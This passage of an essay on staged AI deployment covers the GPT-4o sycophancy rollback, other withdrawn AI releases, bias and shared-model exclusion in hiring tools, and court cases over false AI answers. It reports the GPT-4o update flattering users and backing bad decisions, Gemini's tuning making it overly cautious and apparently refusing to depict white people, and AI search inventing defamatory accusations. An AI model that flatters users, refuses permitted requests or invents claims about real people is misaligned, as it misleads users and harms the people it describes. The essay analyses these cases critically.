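| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late Sunday 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

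ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the episode.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. Testing on more users reduces random error, but the measure itself was wrong, so ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and to help decide whether it was good. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) warn about this kind of reuse in general terms in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and want the tests that assure safety kept separate from those that guide development.

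Willison (2025) argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest mistake was following its automated tests and A/B tests over its testers' objections. That is right, but easier to see afterwards. The testers' complaint was vague, and a company that stopped every launch because something felt off would delay many good updates. OpenAI could also have kept the update with the small group for another week while people read some of the conversations.

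The episode is mixed evidence for iterative deployment. Public use exposed the fault within days, and OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. But a few testers had already sensed that something was wrong, so OpenAI probably didn't need hundreds of millions of users to discover it.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
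- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a version and comment on it before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

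The second change matters most for false answers. Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches, so a model that invented more facts than its predecessor could still have been released. The alpha phase is a weaker safeguard, because volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do. OpenAI also said in its first post that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses the cause more directly, because users may later regret bad advice they enjoyed at first.

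### Effects that a small trial can't show

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind count staged releases and pilot studies among the ways to learn how an AI system affects institutions and society. For example, a hospital might pilot a system while researchers observe how it changes patients' care. Weidinger and colleagues see two main weaknesses in this approach. Findings from one place may not hold elsewhere, and a realistic pilot already exposes people to a system that may be unsafe.

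Small experiments can also mislead because some effects change when everyone adopts the system. Suppose 1,000 job applicants use a chatbot to write their letters and get more interviews than their rivals. If every applicant used it, employers would still offer the same number of interviews, so the advantage would disappear. A small trial can likewise miss harms that only a widely used system can cause, such as publishers losing income to AI summaries.

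Other harms are present in a small trial but too slight to detect. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice raises the share of users who make a serious financial mistake in a given month from 1.0% to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a developer would need a trial of about 163,000 people with the chatbot and as many without it. Among 500 million users, the same effect would mean 500,000 more mistakes a month. The trial would be large by medical standards but include less than 0.1% of the eventual users.

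A developer has to run this kind of comparison before general release, while some people still don't have the system. Weidinger and colleagues note that simply monitoring how people use a system rarely reveals what caused an effect. They add that impact studies done after release come too late to prevent the harm they find.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Many of those who commented on staged deployment thought it would help developers find risks early. Some thought it might miss risks that emerge only at larger scale or among more diverse users, and others pointed out that criminals could wait for the full release. Another worry was that a trial could give false assurance if it missed something major.

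Uuk and colleagues did not include staged deployment among the eight measures they recommended as priorities. The experts they surveyed agreed most about sharing reports of incidents and security threats, which 70% to 91% of them considered effective, depending on the type of risk. Some also wanted companies to report near misses. Sharing incident reports would let developers learn from errors that have already harmed other developers' users, without exposing more people to those errors.

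These are opinions, and only a quarter of the invited experts completed the survey, few of whom worked in industry. They also answered on the assumption that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, so the results probably overstate the value of staged deployment as companies practice it now. Still, the point about scale and diversity fits what happened to Google's AI Overviews.

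### Releases that developers withdrew or changed

The table compares well-known cases. The times run from the release or the faulty update, except where it says otherwise.

| Release | Audience | Fault | Time until the developer acted | What the developer could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, March 2016 | Anyone on Twitter | Racist and sexist posts, many of them provoked by users | 16 hours | Copies of its posts |
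| Meta's science model Galactica, November 2022 | Anyone who opened the demo | Convincing but false science | Three days | Copies of the model |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Users of Google's Gemini app | Historically false images, and apparent refusals to show white people | Three weeks | Copies of the images, and the offense they caused |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Hundreds of millions of people in the US | False and absurd advice | About two weeks, and the feature stayed | Anything people had done on its advice |
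| Apple's news summaries, 2024–25 | Owners of recent iPhones who turned on Apple's AI features | False headlines under publishers' names | About five weeks after the BBC first complained | False alerts that people had already read |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users | Flattery and support for bad decisions | Three days to the first change, five to the end of the rollback | Decisions people had made |
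| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Users of X | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | About 16 hours | Copies of its posts |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Users of X, and people in the photos | Sexualized images of real people without their consent | Two to three weeks, in steps | Copies of the images, and the harm to the people shown |

Tay and Grok's image editing are partly cases of misuse, because users set out to get offensive results. The Apple case is closer to a pure error in an early release. In December 2024, Apple's software showed iPhone users a summary under the BBC's name which falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The users had not asked the system anything. The BBC had published nothing false, but it could not correct the alert.

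All the developers in the table acted within weeks, and some within hours. But the table includes only faults that somebody noticed and made public. It is good evidence that developers respond quickly to public embarrassment, but we can't infer much from it about how long ordinary errors last.

Galactica illustrates how much depends on the public's reaction. Meta trained it on material including 48 million scientific papers and promoted it as a tool for summarizing research and writing encyclopedia articles. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) report that when they asked it about their own fields, it used the right terms but got the details wrong. Only an expert could have caught such mistakes. Meta took the demo down after three days. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts but remained available.

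Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica had made up less than other models, and that people's expectations had been too far from the state of the research. She had an interest in defending the model, but if she was right, Meta withdrew the more accurate system. OpenAI had warned users about false answers more clearly, which may partly explain the different outcomes.

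A long trial can still leave a developer unprepared, as shown by the first AI Overviews, which included advice to put glue on pizza. After the year-long experiment, Google made the summaries available to hundreds of millions of people within about a week and planned to reach more than a billion by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. Participants in the experiment had chosen to try a new kind of search, so they may have asked different questions from the general public.

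Google replied that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview, according to Search Engine Roundtable. By the rule above, a trial would need about 21 million different queries to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that rare. But an overview can be false without violating a content policy, so this figure is not an error rate. Google also complained in *AI Overviews* about "a very large number of faked screenshots". If that is true, public reports can mislead a developer as well as help it, so someone has to check them before correcting anything.

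A correction can also cause new errors. Image generators often show mostly white people, so Google tuned Gemini to produce more diverse images. The results included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo Australia, 2024). Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reports that the company admitted it had gone too far and had also made the system too cautious. In Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google apologized and paused all images of people while it worked on the problem. The GPT-4o update was also meant as an improvement. Each correction therefore needs its own trial, unless the developer restores a version whose faults it already knows.

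Developers were still withdrawing features soon after launch in summer 2026. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a photo tool on Meta's Instagram lasted a week. Meta removed the Instagram tool in July after complaints about privacy (Lacsina, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*). People can object to a feature like this as soon as they hear about it, so Meta probably didn't need a week of public use to discover the problem. It could have asked a few hundred Instagram users beforehand.

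### What a rollback can't undo

Weidinger and colleagues suggest that Collingridge's dilemma about technologies becoming entrenched may only partly apply to software, because developers can update a system after release, at some cost. This is true of the system itself, as OpenAI showed when it quickly restored an earlier version of GPT-4o.

Even withdrawing a system depends on keeping control of it. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online within a week of withdrawing it, and the bot began posting about drugs. When Meta closed the Galactica demo, it kept the model available to researchers who asked for it, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Snoswell and Burgess wrote that anyone could still use the code. Meta was more careful with its next model, Llama, and made researchers apply for access, but someone leaked the weights a week later.

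A rollback also doesn't help people who have already acted on an error. Someone who quit a job because GPT-4o praised the idea may not be able to get the job back.

Developers could repair more than they usually do. A company that stores conversations can often work out who received a particular false answer and send them a correction, much as a carmaker writes to the owners of a faulty model. This would work best for specific factual errors and be much harder for flattery, which affected many answers in different ways. OpenAI didn't mention contacting people who had followed the withdrawn version's advice in either of its posts. Bystanders are harder still to reach, because the developer often doesn't know who they are.

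The size of a trial should therefore depend on how much of the possible harm is permanent. Suppose a developer needs three days to notice and correct a fault that affects one user in 10,000 each day. With a million users, the fault would affect 300 people before the developer corrected it. That may be acceptable if they lose a few minutes each and the developer can tell them the right answer. If the error could cause permanent injury, the developer should begin with far fewer people and have an expert check each answer before anyone acts on it.

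## Why discriminatory errors need separate treatment

Discriminatory errors need separate treatment because they repeatedly harm the same people and because a low overall error rate can hide them. When many employers or lenders use one model, a person it misjudges may also have nowhere else to apply. As with other errors, correcting a discriminatory one comes too late for people it has already harmed. An applicant whom a chatbot ranked too low has missed the interview, and longer unemployment makes the next one harder to get.

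### How an average hides a group

Suppose a group makes up 1% of a chatbot's users, and the chatbot gets 20% of their requests wrong. These errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate (1% × 20%). If the error rate for everyone else is 1.8%, the overall rate is about 2%, so the developer can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy while the chatbot gets one in five of the group's requests wrong. If the chatbot has a billion users, the group includes ten million people.

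A trial won't reveal the group's higher error rate unless the developer looks for it. In a random sample of 10,000 answers, the developer should expect 200 wrong ones, compared with about 182 if the chatbot treated the group like everyone else. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 14. To measure the group's error rate to within two percentage points, the developer needs about 1,500 answers to members of the group. It could get them from a random sample of 150,000 answers or, more easily, by recruiting testers from the group.

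The average also misrepresents each person's prospects, which ex ante contractualists use to judge a release. A member of this group faces 11 times as many errors as other users and may have been better off with the baseline. A developer that hasn't measured the group's error rate can't honestly tell its members that the release is in their interest.

Pooling different jobs can hide discrimination in the same way. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, screened by pymetrics, a company whose software assessed applicants by how they played online games. In the United States, a hiring process may prompt an investigation if it selects a group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended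 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so its screening seemed to pass this test.

When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to these positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the group it recommended most often, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. The games did not ask about race, and the company tried to remove bias from every model it built.

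Comparisons between broad groups can also hide gaps that affect smaller groups within them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 résumés. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. If two such gaps were equally large, a test that compared only Black and White applicants would show no difference.

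### When many employers share a model

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of the effect of shared errors. Three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If they reject different people, all ten candidates still have a chance somewhere. If all three reject the same two, those two have no chance at any of the companies, even though each company's error rate is still 20%.

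Sharing a model can also be bad for the employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that the algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both used their own recruiters.

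The reason is that a firm choosing second from a shared list has to take the list's second choice, while a firm with its own list often gets a fresh first choice. Two conditions have to hold:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the person at the top of either list is still better, on average, than the second person on it.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

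A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still make better hires than the recruiters. The theorem is about the quality of the people hired, and Kleinberg and Raghavan treat the danger to rejected applicants as a separate concern.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) devised a measure of that danger, which divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. All three would reject 12.5% of them if their decisions were independent, so if all three actually reject 25%, the measure is 2. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised this measure. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model to each task.

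Toups and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial products for recognizing speech, judging the tone of a text and reading emotions in faces. They examined three companies' products for each task. On one set of spoken commands, the three products had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%.

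Later versions did little for these cases. When a product improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both competitors had got wrong, though these made up 27% of the items it could have improved on. This weakens the promise to correct errors after release, because a falling error rate may not help people for whom no other product works.

The pymetrics data show shared rejection in real hiring. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate per position was 41.8%. If every position had that rate and rejections were independent, about one person in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. Rejection rates vary between positions, so the true chance figure is higher, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. They found no such excess in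 an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies.

The researchers could not tell whether the people rejected ten times would have done the jobs well. They also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and each person got recommendations from at least 52 of them. So the software had not shut anyone out completely, but some people would have had to apply very widely to get a recommendation.

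### Whether shared models leave more people out

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theory, and the philosopher Brian Hedden now think critics have exaggerated the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. If a firm's first choice has taken another job, it hires the next person on its list. Other recent theory is also fairly reassuring. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results can improve greatly when firms act strategically instead of simply following the algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in the kind of market it models, sharing an algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

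A simulation with real résumés in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives some support to both sides. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. But in a simulated market where each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who got jobs had more offers to choose from if all firms used the same model, so they ended up with employers they liked better.

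Hedden and Raghavan have a good answer to the fear that shared models cause unemployment, but it is weaker for loans, because lenders don't have a fixed number to give out. If every bank uses the same cutoff score, a person whose score is wrongly below that cutoff gets no loan, and the loan doesn't necessarily go to someone else.

Discrimination depends on who goes without as well as how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if we know nothing about the algorithms, a given group is as likely to be shut out entirely by one shared algorithm as by a mixture of them. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, a shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut a group out, but a mixture still could by chance. Real biases are usually milder, and we can learn little about them from these extreme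 cases.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, argues that people excluded by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She suggests that firms make some screening decisions at random. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the screening is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job.

### Recent tests of language models in hiring

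Researchers usually test for bias by changing the name or age on a résumé and keeping the qualifications the same. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona gave ten language models a job advertisement and two short profiles, and asked which person to call for an interview. They covered 76 occupations and varied one profile's race, sex and age, making 121,600 requests to each version of each model.

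The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants, with the largest gaps for age. Applicants over 40 were 1 to 13 percentage points less likely to get the call than those under 40, depending on the model. Bone and colleagues also counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. If each model's choice had been independently random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded.

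| Applicants | Share excluded |
|---|---|
| All, with models trained only to predict text | 5.6% |
| All, with the finished models | 17.3% |
| Under 40, with the finished models | 14.5% |
| Over 40, with the finished models | 20.1% |

Most of the rise from 5.6% to 17.3% came from the finished models agreeing about qualifications, which employers would want. Bias explains the gap between the age groups. The models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and the profiles were less detailed than real résumés, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models.

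Other studies also found bias in a direction many people would not expect. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of résumés each, and found that only one favored names common among White people. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. A man who loses an interview because of his sex has the same complaint as a woman who does.

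*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias between groups when models compared résumés with a clear job description. But one model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with names associated with Hispanic men and 85 with names associated with South Asian women. If an employer interviewed only people who scored 80 or more, that difference would decide who got an interview.

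Together, the studies show that bias varies with the model, the task and the trait. A developer can't assume that its model shares the biases of past employers, or that a model with no racial bias treats older people fairly.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known court case on AI screening is still undecided. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform. The employers' association ASE reports that some rejections came at one or two in the morning, which he took as a sign that software had made the decision. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he alleges disparate impact, meaning the software disadvantages some groups more than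 others, whether or not anyone intended it.

According to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*, employers have rejected more than 1.1 billion applications through Workday's platform, but nobody has shown how many of these the AI features influenced. In May 2025 the court in that case provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. Workday had warned that this could mean hundreds of millions of people. The court responded in its order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

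More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that allows the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On November 10 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

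- There is no evidence that the AI features scored most of the people who joined.
- Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- Applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

The last argument would be stronger if it compared how often the two sets of employers rejected similar people. Applicants everywhere get rejected or hear nothing back, so reports of both from each set of employers reveal little. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. Until a court or an independent study examines the software's decisions, the case is evidence that discrimination is hard to prove after release, but not that Workday's software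 discriminates.

### The case for releasing a biased system

Human recruiters discriminate too. In an American experiment from 2004, résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarizes similar evidence about women, older people and religious minorities. If a developer withholds a less biased system, human recruiters will keep screening applicants.

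Human bias varies between employers, however. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the racial bias, so an applicant could often avoid it by applying elsewhere. The next table uses a hypothetical example to compare recruiters who decide independently with a less biased model that every employer uses. In both cases, 1,000 people from a disadvantaged group each apply for ten jobs, and other applicants have a 10% chance of a call.

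| | Independent recruiters | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a call for each application | 8% | 9.5% |
| Total calls | 800 | 950 |
| People who get no call | 434 | 905 |

The shared model cuts the gap between the group and other applicants by three-quarters, yet more than twice as many people in the group get no calls, because the same 95 people get every call. This case is extreme, since real models agree only partly and employers who can't hire their first choice would call others. But it shows that a model can be less biased on average and still leave more people without a call.

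Doctors can also make the same errors as one another. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease and found that the dermatologists were right or wrong together more often than the models were. But only the models were right or wrong together more often for patients with darker skin.

Defenders of a shared model also point out that it is easier to inspect and correct than thousands of recruiters. Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in having one ranking that explains every outcome. A developer could correct the model overnight, while employers might need years to change their recruiters' habits. But an audit can miss a problem if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers at pymetrics had published an analysis that pooled all the positions and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Outsiders found the problem only because the company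 voluntarily gave them its data.

### Evidence to gather before release

The strongest argument for early release is that some faults appear only in use. This argument is weaker for many discriminatory errors, because a developer can look for them without exposing anyone to them. The developer of a hiring system can change the names on thousands of résumés and compare the scores before any employer has the system. It can also run the system on past applications without acting on the results, which would reveal bias that doesn't depend on names, as in the pymetrics games.

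People who object to the release need to see error rates for each group, for combinations such as older women, and for each kind of job. The tests need enough people to detect differences between groups. If a system selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, which is exactly the four-fifths limit, a developer needs about 390 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer should also count how often different employers' versions of the system reject the same person, and compare that with the number expected by chance. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run such tests across companies, since no single employer can see the whole pattern.

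Defenders of the release should have to show that the system is less biased than the recruiters it would replace. The developer could test this by sending the same altered résumés to both. Comparing the system with the average for all recruiters isn't enough, because it may be less biased than the worst employers but more biased than the fairest.

Current rules require less. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. Merging data this way hid the discrimination at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that employers have decided for themselves whether the law covers them.

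If the evidence is mixed, a developer can release the system with a safeguard, such as requiring each employer to have a person read a random tenth of the applications that the model rejects. If the model wrongly rejects all ten of someone's applications, there would then be about a 65% chance that a person reads at least one of them. The developer would also learn from the readers' decisions which groups the model keeps underrating.

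## Who must answer for early errors

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested the word "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam, when users typed the name of a Munich publishing house. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed tricks, such as signing customers up for subscriptions without their knowledge, and advised readers how to protect themselves. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first source cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

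The publisher and its subsidiary were bystanders, since other people ran the searches. On February 2 their lawyers complained to Google by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar overview.

On May 28 a regional court held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal. The publishers had asked for an interim order, which protects them against repetition but doesn't compensate them for customers who had already believed the overview.

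### The Munich court on warnings

German courts have long treated conventional search engines as indirect participants in any violation on the pages they list, a category that Vetrugno (2026) contrasts with direct liability. A search engine normally has to act only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. Google's system had composed new text and added claims found in none of its sources, and only Google could influence the algorithms. The publishers also couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

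Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where many people read only the headline and the publisher is liable for a false one even if the article inside would correct it. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link anyway, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. This is a good reply to any developer that promotes a system as a way to avoid looking things up but relies on a warning that users should check its answers.

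The court left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained twice. But it refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, since Google could have compared the overview with its own sources. If developers have to act only after a complaint, they can release a system, wait for the first victims to report errors, and then correct those errors. This approach is close to iterative deployment. It leaves the first victims with the harm and the work of finding its cause, and it can't help people who never learn what the system told others about them.

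Other German rulings are less clear-cut. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but found that the disputed one was not false, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat overviews that mentioned cheap imitations of branded perfumes as Google's own advertising. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the Berlin and Munich rulings could both be right because the Berlin case was about trademarks and the perfume texts stayed close to the linked pages, while the Munich overview made claims of its own.

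Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation. Google could, for example, stop showing overviews for any search that combined a company's name with the word "scam". That would protect honest publishers, but people dealing with real fraudsters would lose a useful warning. The Munich court noted that Google had offered no evidence for its claim that liability would make AI in search impossible.

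### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Warnings helped OpenAI win the best-known American case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damage for which he could recover money. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. AEI quotes the court's finding that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information from that period. Riehl realized within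 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

The two courts' reasoning differs, but so do the facts. In Georgia one reader saw the answer and didn't believe it. In Munich the answer was available to anyone who accepted Google's suggestion, and it came without such specific warnings. A warning that makes readers doubt an answer also protects the person the answer is about, but that person, who never agreed to the warning, gets no protection if readers ignore it. So it seems fair to count a warning in the developer's favor only if there is reason to think it works. Tedone expects this to become harder to show as people come to trust AI more.

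Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent facts. Under that rule, nearly every release discussed here would be negligent. The court answered that such a rule would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how much care the developer took (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters had offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable company would have taken, and OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts industry-leading.

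Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a weak case, but notes a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, since OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets them. If every leading developer skips a cheap check, skipping it can look reasonable by those standards. A court could instead compare the cost of the check with the harm it would prevent. Under that test, a developer with a billion users would have to do more than a developer with a thousand.

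### American cases still in progress

Three suits against Google involve more serious harm or repeated complaints:

- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $100 million. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and customers then canceled contracts. The case returned to a state court in January 2026.
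- Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued for $15 million over false statements by Google's AI tools. In Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a judge refused in July to dismiss the case.
- James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. He says the false claims continued until late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them.

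These are allegations, and a refusal to dismiss a case means only that it can continue. In Starbuck's case, the judge put off the newest legal questions, according to Claims Journal (2026). Public figures in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Starbuck says he learned from the chatbot that Google had deliberately biased its model against him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory "sensational". The output of a chatbot that invents accusations against Starbuck is also weak evidence against Google. A record of ignored complaints, like the one Keene alleges, would be much better evidence.

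Developers may not be able to rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect text an AI system generates. But some disputes end without a court deciding who was right. Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck, and Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* includes a case that went to private arbitration.

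Audience size matters in defamation because the damage depends on who reads the statement. Suppose 200 potential customers look up a roofing company each month, and an AI system falsely tells them that it cheats people. If 1% of them use the system, two people a month read the claim. If the system's answer appears above everyone's search results, all 200 do. The company may struggle to prove either number because, as Tedone points out, answers vary between users and many are seen by only one person. In England a claimant also has to show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult without knowing how many people saw the answer. The developer may have records that could show this, so a court could reasonably expect it to produce them.

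### European rules that count users

Two European laws take reach into account directly.

| Law | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model has high-impact capabilities, presumed if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, or the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
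| Digital Services Act, for very large platforms and search engines | The service has an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, and the Commission designates it | Assess and reduce systemic risks every year and pay for independent audits |

Under the AI Act, the number of users matters only when the Commission itself decides whether a model poses a systemic risk. It considers seven criteria, including the model's size, training data and abilities. Another is the model's impact on the EU market, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission also considers the number of registered end users, which has no threshold. A weak chatbot with 100 million European users is therefore not automatically a systemic risk, however often it is wrong. The Munich court also found that the AI Act gave the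 publishers only a right to complain to a regulator.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to a rule based on audience size. Its threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, regardless of how capable the technology is. Google Search has been listed as above the threshold since 2023. A listed company must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to affect those risks critically. This requirement could cover a new kind of AI summary.

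A threshold can take effect too late for a product that grows quickly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, just under the limit. In the next six months the average rose to 120.4 million. After the Commission designates a service, the company still has four months before the extra duties apply. By then, many errors that an assessment might have prevented could already have happened.

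It is also unclear how much of a chatbot the Digital Services Act covers. The act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT's search feature seems to fit, but an answer that draws only on what the model learned in training involves no search. On a separate question, the Munich court ruled that Google couldn't use the act's protections for companies that host other people's content. A service can lose those protections regardless of how many users it has, and being very large doesn't by itself make a company liable for a false answer.

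### The new Product Liability Directive

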